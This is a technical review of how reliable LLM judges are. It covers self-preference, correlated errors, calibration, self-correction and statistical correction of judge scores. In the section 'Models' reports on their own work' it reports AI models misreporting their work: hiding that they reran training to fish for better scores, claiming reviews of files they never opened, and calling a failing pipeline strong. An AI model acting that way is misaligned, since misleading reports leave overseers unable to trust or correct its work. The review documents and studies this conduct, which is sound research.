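More recently, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) had judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from the same families, but never answers that the judge itself had written. A family's answers got about 7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. Those answers were also more predictable to that judge, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families' answers.

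When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to a statistical model that already controlled for quality and length, the estimated family effect fell by 61% but remained statistically significant. They treat the drop as a description of their data rather than proof that predictability causes the effect, since predictable answers may share other features that raise the judge's scores.

### Both explanations tested on the same judges

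Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open-weight judges, using the ratio of false-pass rates from the previous section. To test familiarity, they sorted all answers by perplexity to the judge and recalculated the ratio within the most predictable quarter. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio there should be about 1. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each answer. They also grouped answers by length, this time for all 12 judges.

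| The judge's own answers | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the most predictable quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Recognised as its own | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Not recognised | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |

On LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, self-preference persisted among the most predictable quarter of answers, with a ratio of 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). This weakens the familiarity explanation but doesn't rule it out, because predictability can still vary widely within that quarter, and the judge's own answers may still be the most predictable in it. The HealthBench figure is weak evidence either way, since these nine judges' ratios there average about 1 even without the control.

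Recognition made a bigger difference. On LiveCodeBench, judges were much more lenient with code they recognised as their own (1.88). When they didn't recognise their own code, they were stricter with it than with other models' code (0.72). But a judge might claim an answer as its own *because* it thinks the answer is right, in which case recognition wouldn't be the cause of the lenient verdict.

The effect of length is even larger on LiveCodeBench. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate, which would let any bias affect the judgment more.

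### Relatives and shared training data

Family bias can be as strong as self-preference on both code and medical questions. In Pombal and colleagues' LiveCodeBench test, GPT-oss-120B's ratio was about 6 for its own failing code and about 9 for failing code by GPT-5, the only other model from its family in the study.

Models from different developers can also be related through training data. Developers often train one model on another's answers, and the new model picks up some of the older one's wording and habits. If the older model then acts as judge, it grades text that resembles its own. Li and colleagues (2025) call this *preference leakage*. According to Pombal and colleagues' summary of the finding, judges can favour models trained on synthetic data that the judges generated. The same could happen if a model related to the judge generated the data.

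Using a different model as the judge may not remove self-preference. A model from the same family may share the bias, and a model from another company may have helped train the model being graded. Outsiders often can't check whether it did, because many developers don't publish where their training data came from.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Hiding the models' names is the most obvious remedy, but it does little about the bias that comes from the text. Ansari and colleagues had their eight judges rank the answers to 200 medical questions with and without the models' names. Showing the names *reduced* the average bias from 1.24 positions to 1.15, a small but statistically significant difference of 0.094.

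Chae and colleagues found that labels alone could create self-preference in judges that had shown none overall when grading selections of story ingredients blind. For each of ten judges, they formed 40 pairs of selections that the judge had marked about equally, one its own and one by another model. Some selections appear in more than one pair because each model had made only 30. The judge then marked both selections in each pair under a true label and a false one ("your own selection" or "another language model").

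Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 out of 7, and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5. All ten judges gave higher marks under the "own" label. Compared with the blind marks, the "own" label raised scores and the other label lowered them. The selection's actual source changed the average by only about 0.02.

The two results are compatible. Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own, while Ansari and colleagues gave model names. A judge may not recognize "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name. Panickssery and colleagues also found that swapping labels could reverse the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, though only on one of their two sets of news articles. Hiding authorship is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and prevents the bias that labels can add.

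### Rewriting the answers

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the text itself. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving a short reason for each choice. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, another model replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms, and the judge then chose between the answers again.

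This small change made judges choose the correct answer more often. Kimi K2's accuracy on these cases rose from 28.8% to 32.2%, and Mistral Small 24B's from 26.8% to 33.5%. Both still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

Lower answer quality doesn't seem to explain the synonyms' effect. Human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality, and the judges' verdicts changed much more when the altered answer was their own than when it was another model's.

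That second check matters because not every vote for a judge's own wrong answer is self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of task, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were 6.5 and 7.6 percentage points less likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers. Only Llama 4 Scout showed self-preference, at 6.5 points.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Judges became better at identifying their own answer and favoured it more, although the researchers had expected the paraphrase to remove the remaining clues to authorship. Their explanation is that, once the styles matched, the judge picked the answer it agreed with.

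Agreement is thus a third possible cause, besides recognition and familiarity. The result also fits poorly with the familiarity explanation, under which a judge should like a rival's answer more once it is reworded in the judge's own style. However, a judge that had got the question wrong may have paraphrased the correct argument less convincingly, which could explain part of the result.

If a judge favors an answer because it agrees with the content, rewording the answer can't remove that bias without changing what it says. Giving the judge a correct reference answer is more promising, because the judge can rely on the reference instead of its own answer. In Krumdick and colleagues' study of finance questions, references greatly improved judges' verdicts on questions the judges themselves had answered incorrectly, although the study didn't measure self-preference separately.

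### Changing what the judge has to decide

A rubric might cause self-preference if its criteria reward the judge's own style. To test this, Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria for 100 of the questions and asked for a ranking by overall quality instead. The average bias was 1.26 positions, compared to 1.22 with the rubric on all 620 questions, so the rubric wasn't the cause.

Self-preference can still depend on the kind of criterion. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that judges over-credited their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on others. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest checking those criteria first.

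Yang and colleagues had their judge choose the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won most of the five comparisons won overall. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to sway all five choices than to sway a single overall judgment.

They tried this on four models with strong self-preference, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was below 20%. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers.

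Asking for more reasoning is a less reliable remedy. In the same experiment, having the judge explain its reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes increased the bias. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval. From the default setting to the highest, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The confidence intervals overlap, and the ratio can rise just because a judge makes fewer mistakes about other models' answers.

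### Judge panels

Synonyms and separate criteria are meant to change a judge's verdict, whereas a panel leaves each judge's bias unchanged and relies on the other judges to outweigh it. If a panel averages the marks of $J$ judges and only one favours a model by $b$ points, the model's average mark rises by $b/J$ points. The increase is larger if a related model is also on the panel.

Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judge from each of five families into a panel that decides by majority vote. The table compares each judge's self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench with the panel's ratio for the same model's code.

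| Model | Judging its own code | Judged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel greatly reduced the ratio for GPT-5 but didn't bring it down to 1. Some of the remaining excess may not be bias, because the panel's ratios are highest for the models that program best, and a strong model's few mistakes are hard for any judge to spot. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the panel shares. On IFEval, none of the panel's improvements was statistically significant.

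It is less clear how to choose the panel's members. Pombal and colleagues conclude that accurate judges contribute most to reducing the bias and that diversity of model families matters less. But their regression doesn't support choosing members by accuracy alone. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the panel's own ratio, and in it higher accuracy is associated with higher self-preference. Membership does affect results, since changing the mix of families in Awuni and colleagues' data altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

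A simple improvement is to leave out each judge's verdict on its own answers. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 across all eight judges, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without the two models' verdicts on their own answers, the averages are about 4.67 and 4.47, which puts Sonnet ahead. Also leaving out verdicts on other models from the judge's own family would deal with family bias, if enough unrelated judges remain, but not with preference leakage between families.

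### Scorers that write no answers

ROUGE, METEOR and cross-encoders don't generate text, so they have no answers of their own to recognise or favour. But a cross-encoder learns from labels that a language model may have produced, and that model may be more lenient with wrong answers from its own model family. If features of the text cause that leniency, the cross-encoder can learn the same features and reproduce the bias.

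This is an inference from how these scorers are trained, not a measured result. The effect is probably small for BERT-as-a-Judge, which was trained on Nemotron's labels, because the answers were short and checkable and people agreed with nearly all the labels they reviewed. The risk is greater for the encoders that Alam and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1's ratings of qualities such as clarity and informativeness, because a labeller's taste has more influence on those ratings.

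Researchers could test this by training two copies of an encoder on the same answers, one with labels from a language model and the other with labels from people. If only the first copy scores wrong answers from the labelling model's family higher than other wrong answers, the bias came from the labels.

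## Whether a model can tell that its own answer, or a peer's, is wrong

Even a model that doesn't favour its own answers can miss its own mistakes, because the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake also keeps the model from noticing it. If a model learned the wrong date for a treaty in training, it may still think the date is right when it checks its answer.

Self-checking can still sometimes work. A model may have produced a wrong date with low confidence, which is a sign that the date could be wrong. Some answers are also much easier to check than to produce, such as a Sudoku, which can take an hour to solve but a minute to check.

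### Calibration and ranking

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it how likely its answer is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to longer tasks.

Confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, a program sorts $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence and calculates the *expected calibration error*:

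$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. The *Brier score* works answer by answer instead. It is the average of $(c-z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero. Researchers measure the separation with AUROC, the probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

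Here are three made-up models that each answer 100 questions and get 78 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 60% on 40 (24 right) | 0 | 0.150 | 0.71 |
| B | 78% on all 100 | 0 | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| C | 99% on 60 answers (54 right), 90% on 40 (24 right) | 0.174 | 0.191 | 0.71 |

Model C is badly overconfident, but its confidence is more useful than B's. The 40 answers with the lower confidence contain 16 of C's 22 errors, while a random 40 would contain about nine, so someone with time to review only 40 should choose those. A program can also easily correct C's confidence, using a sample of marked answers, by replacing 99% with 90% and 90% with 60%, but this kind of correction can't help B.

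### How well current models estimate their own success

Kaddour and colleagues tested coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software projects. An agent wrote a patch for each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. Some second agents saw only the task, others saw the finished patch, and others saw the patch and were told to look for bugs.

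| Model | Actual success | Estimate after seeing the patch | AUROC: task only | AUROC: patch | AUROC: patch, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The estimates were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Newer models would succeed more often on these tasks, which would shrink the gap even if their self-assessment were no better. The AUROC figures are more worrying because they are close to what guessing would give. They are also imprecise, since there were only 100 tasks (the 95% interval for GPT's 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70).

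All three models ranked the tasks slightly better *before* seeing the patch, though the differences aren't statistically significant. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence that a model can solve a problem from confidence that a particular answer is right. This distinction could explain the differences, because a model may be able to judge difficulty from the task alone, while a neat patch can look right even if it doesn't work.

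Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good and bad patches (by 11 and 12 points), so it only shifted them down overall. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates gave far better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30. But GPT's ranking was so weak that the corrected estimates must mostly lie near 35%, much like model B's. For Gemini and Claude, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more on failing patches, as a useful check should, though again the differences weren't significant.

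A model's doubt could be as uninformative as its confidence. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points).

The estimates were too high in every combination of rating model and patch-writing model, so favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches higher than those of other models, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own.

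Small models can be even worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The probabilities they assign to words separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better, so those probabilities contain information about correctness that the stated percentages don't reflect.

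Training can help a model signal when its answer may be wrong. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to report its confidence after reasoning still made mistakes, but it reported low confidence for most of them. With open-weight models, developers can also use the model's internal vectors instead of its stated confidence. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used these vectors to predict whether agents would succeed at command-line, database and Python tasks, and did so better than methods based on the generated text. They tested only three models, with up to 14 billion parameters.

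### Whether checking is easier than producing

A developer can put self-checking to work by generating answers until the model accepts one. If the model gets a share $a$ of answers right, and the check passes a share $t$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones, then after enough attempts the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)f}$$

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement, precision minus $a$, the *verifier gain*. Suppose that $a$ is 60% and $t$ is 90%. A check that passes 20% of wrong answers raises accuracy among the answers that pass to 87%, but one that passes 60% of wrong answers raises it only to 69%. In the second case, 31% of the answers the model approves are wrong.

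Lu and colleagues measured how much open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gain from checking answers on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Gains were largest overall on mathematics and logic puzzles, as one would expect if those answers are easier to check.

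Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that a separate check finds little in recent reasoning models' answers because these models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes that remain after this self-checking are mostly ones the model can't detect.

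### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *self-correction*, a model judges its answer and then revises it. Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models couldn't yet do this for reasoning problems. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that models often failed to improve without outside feedback, and that some earlier successes had depended on access to the correct answers. Revision could also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

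Stav and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and found gains on many tasks. The table compares two of them. In SAT problems, a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, so it can check a solution one condition at a time. The multiple-choice questions come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts of changed answers.

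| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers spoiled | HLE: wrong answers fixed | HLE: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models could clearly tell good solutions from bad ones. On HLE, four of the five threw away more than half of their right answers, yet every model's score went up. This was possible because only 10% to 17% of those four models' answers were right, so they had few to lose. With so few right answers, the last column is also only approximate for these models.

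If revision fixes a share $w$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of right ones, it raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below

$$\frac{w}{w+s}$$

The threshold for Claude Haiku 4.5 on HLE is 14%, and its starting accuracy was 11%. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 50%, revision would have cut its score to about 18%. Mistral's threshold on SAT is 89%, so revision there helps all but the best solvers.

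The HLE revisions look more like second attempts than corrections. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a fresh attempt that ignores the first answer, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation alone. Finding the mistake seems to be the hard part. *AhaPro* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models corrected their reasoning better when they were told where the error was.

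### Models' reports on their own work

A gap in knowledge can't explain every wrong self-assessment. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a new way of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that, after allowing for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement of a recent human method, and that Fable's achieved none.

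Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods they had drawn on.

The models' transcripts show they recognised that reruns would inflate the scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This information was missing from the report, so a better-informed model wouldn't necessarily have written a more accurate one. Owen and Bye leave open whether the omission was deliberate. The test covered a single research task, but a later model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved similarly. It based its method on the human one, which it had probably memorised, without saying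 so.

Omissions are common on simpler work too. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. So roughly half of all runs ended in a misleading report, and these runs missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file.

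Agents sometimes report on their work before measuring it. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, one agent said its pipeline was in a strong state when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

### Peers with the same blind spots

A model can catch another model's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistic with the same form as Cohen's $\kappa$ to measure how often models make the same mistakes. The statistic is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and it also accounts for which wrong answers each model favours.

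In one study, nine language models judged the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without reference answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held for every judge after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

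A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as right, even without favouritism. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

### What three judges are worth

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so paying for two extra judges doesn't improve accuracy.

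*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured where real judges fall between these extremes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 400 pairs with known labels. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The table applies that figure to hypothetical judges who are right 80% of the time, assuming they give one shared verdict on 56% of questions and decide independently on the rest.

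| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 11.6% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 98.5% | 85.4% |

The majority loses about half of its advantage over a single judge, and unanimity loses nearly all of its value as a guarantee. A common summary is the *effective number* of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

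where $\rho$ is the average correlation between errors. For three judges and a $\rho$ of 0.56, it is 1.4. This means that averaging the three reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.4 independent judges would. It doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

The real judges were right 92% of the time on average. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would have been right 98% of the time, but the real judges' majority vote was right only 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, their majority vote (68%) was less accurate than the average judge (71%).

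Wrong labels may explain part of the correlation between judges' errors. If 4% of the labels are wrong, three judges that make no errors will all appear to be wrong on those pairs. If each judge also makes independent errors on 4% of pairs, it will seem to be right about 92% of the time, and the judges' errors will have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that label noise barely changed their estimate for ten open-weight judges, but those judges were right only 63% of the time, and wrong labels matter much more when real errors are rare.

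*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used better labels, each the majority view of 100 people on how two sentences relate. Nine judges from seven model families gave only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, and the last four judges added almost nothing. The sentences are often ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be readings that differ from most people's, but that is still a problem for a developer who wants the judge to match people.

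Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' data, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 between Gemini models. Lu and colleagues found a clear advantage for checking across model families, but they used smaller models from 2025 and a different measure. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all 11 was less accurate (91.5%) than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

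Forecasts can be just as misleading when models agree. The three models Kaddour and colleagues tested made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks before seeing any patches, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### The judge's character

Judges can also differ for reasons unrelated to knowledge. AI companies train their models to have a particular character, or set of dispositions and values. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score identical stories. The scores varied with the judge's character, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family.

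Updating a judge's character could therefore change every score even when the answers stay the same. Comparing models under one fixed judge avoids that problem, as long as its character doesn't favour some kinds of story over others.

### Flagging answers and certifying results

A model can flag answers for review as long as it ranks them better than chance. Overconfidence does no harm here, since a person can start with the lowest scores even if they are all high. But the ranking has to be tested on the task in question. Flagging saves a lot of work at an AUROC of 0.71, as in the made-up example, but at 0.55 it is hardly better than picking answers at random.

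Reviewers should also check some high-confidence answers, because mistakes caused by missing knowledge end up among them. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, 62% of the estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher. A correct reference answer can expose such mistakes, as it did for the judges in *No Free Labels*.

Letting a model revise its own work makes sense when it can check each requirement separately, as in SAT. Even then, a program that checks the requirements is better if someone can write one.

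Certifying a model's performance requires an accurate estimate of its actual success rate. An agent that predicts 73% success but achieves 35% can't certify itself, and agreement from two similar models adds little evidence. People can estimate the true success rate to within about 10 percentage points by marking 100 randomly chosen answers.

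## When to score without an LLM judge

The right scorer depends mainly on what is available to compare an answer with and what the score is for. A simpler scorer is usually a better choice than an LLM judge if it is accurate enough for the task.

### Matching the scorer to the answer

A program should do the scoring whenever it can verify the answer. It can check multiple-choice letters, numbers, code that comes with tests, and compliance with instructions such as a word limit. The main difficulty is finding the answer in the text. In early tests for *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that models lost marks for right answers in the wrong format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Their final grader accepts the letter, the text of the option or both, ignores capitalization and punctuation,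 and tries to allow for negation.

A developer can look for this problem by reading 50 randomly chosen answers that the program rejected. If none of them is correct, the true share of rejected answers that are correct is probably below 6%. Faulty questions are harder to fix. Physicians reviewing questions in Medmarks found some that referred to a missing ECG or summary, and no scorer can grade those properly.

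Cross-encoders suit short answers that have a correct reference but vary in wording. BERT-as-a-Judge was about as accurate on such answers as LLM judges 60 times its size. It can also score answers from new models. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left a model's answers out of the training data, the encoder's accuracy on them fell by at most three percentage points in any category. A cross-encoder is a poor choice if the answers are much longer than its training examples or in another language, or if a good answer could contain different facts from the reference.

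Overlap metrics have three good uses. The first is scoring answers that should stay close to a reference, such as solutions to German law exams, but the metrics fail if the references are poor. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU with users' votes on about 900 pairs of chatbot replies. With references from a strong model, BLEU agreed with over 72% of the votes. With references from a model of 0.5 billion parameters, it agreed with 60.9%, less than the 65.1% achieved by always choosing the longer reply.

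Another use is the *regression check*, in which a developer reruns a fixed set of questions after each change to a system and compares the new answers with approved old ones. Someone should read any new answer with a low ROUGE score, though it isn't necessarily worse than the old one. The check can miss small but serious changes, such as an added "never", so critical facts need their own tests.

Overlap metrics can also be used to check an LLM judge's ranking, because they don't consider which model wrote an answer. If the judge ranks its own developer's model first and METEOR doesn't, a person should read a sample of the answers. Overlap scores do add information. When Chang and colleagues averaged BLEU with a reward model's score, the result agreed with users more often than either score did alone. The check is no longer independent if one of the competing models wrote the references.

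LLM judges are the best option for scoring the quality of open-ended answers that have no adequate reference, such as advice, conversation or fiction. This doesn't hold if the judge is related to one of the models being scored, if it couldn't answer the questions itself, or if nobody has checked its verdicts against people's on the same task.

If there is a good reference, the judge should have it, along with instructions for using it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight judges on five sets of human preferences. The judges averaged 72.3% accuracy with a basic prompt and no references, and 74.0% with references from GPT-4o but little guidance. They averaged 79.1% when the prompt told them to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each answer matched it.

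### Two equal systems, one biased judge

Suppose an LLM judge grades 300 of its own answers and 300 from another model. Both models answer two thirds of the questions correctly. The judge passes 95% of the correct answers from each model, but it passes a larger share of its own wrong answers than of the other model's.

| | Rival's answers | Judge's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
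| Wrong answers passed | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Reported score | 70.0% | 76.7% |

The judge reports a lead of 6.7 percentage points between equal systems. If $\theta$ is the true share of right answers, $t$ the true-pass rate (the share of right answers that the judge passes) and $f$ the false-pass rate, the reported score is

$$p=\theta t+(1-\theta)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

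The second formula comes from disease screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. In the example it gives

$$\text{rival: } \frac{0.700-0.20}{0.95-0.20}=66.7\%,\qquad \text{own: } \frac{0.767-0.40}{0.95-0.40}=66.7\%$$

The correction works only because it uses a separate false-pass rate for each system. If the developer pooled the labelled answers and used the average rate of 30% for both, the corrected scores would be 61.5% and 71.8%, and the false lead would grow to 10.3 points. With shared rates, $f$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the reported gap is divided by $t-f$. Since $t-f$ is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, a shared correction always widens the gap.

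This also happens with real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, so a negative figure puts Qwen ahead.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
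| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In every row, using shared error rates moved the estimate further from the truth, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion would have looked well supported. Self-preference can't be the cause, because Mistral Large isn't related to either model and Gemma 4 underrated the model from its own family. Error rates can differ between systems for many reasons, so developers should measure them separately for each system, even when the judge has no apparent connection to them.

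Using separate rates removes the false confidence but can make the estimate very imprecise. For Mistral's verdicts on biology, the interval runs from −63.5 to +52.8. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones ($t-f$ was 0.09), and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11.

### How to check a scorer

To check the scorer, the developer takes a random sample of answers from each system. People grade them without seeing which system wrote them or what the scorer decided. The developer uses one part of the sample to choose the pass mark and the other to measure the error rates, because a pass mark chosen to fit one set of answers will look more accurate on those answers than on new ones.

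Someone who uses the pass mark to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer needs a score that works as a probability. BERT-as-a-Judge's raw scores are somewhat too extreme for this, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a standard correction makes them almost perfectly calibrated. With their setting, the correction lowers a raw score of 95% to about 84%.

A random-pairing baseline, like the shuffled answers in the Reddit study, takes almost no extra work and shows how much of a score does not depend on the question.

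The size of the sample limits how precise the corrected score can be. If people mark 200 answers and two thirds are right, only about 67 wrong answers are left for estimating the false-pass rate. A measured rate of 40% then has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and that uncertainty carries over into the corrected score.

A developer with enough human labels to measure a judge's error rates can also use them to estimate a system's accuracy directly, and it may be better to do that and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula gives a more precise estimate than the same labels alone, assuming that the judge can score unlimited further answers. For the formula to do better, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be at least 85% accurate, and more accurate still when the system's own accuracy is far from 50%.

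For a single accuracy figure, human labels alone are the better choice on some tasks, even when a strong judge is available. None of the seven judges tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena votes, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

### Combining a few human marks with many automatic ones

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the scorer in a different way. It starts with the human marks and uses the automatic scores only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

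$$\hat\theta=\bar{Y}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of the labelled answers that people marked right, $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the same answers that the scorer passed, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the share it passed in a much larger unlabelled set. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, while a refinement called PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest uncertainty. For a useless scorer, that $\lambda$ is close to 0.

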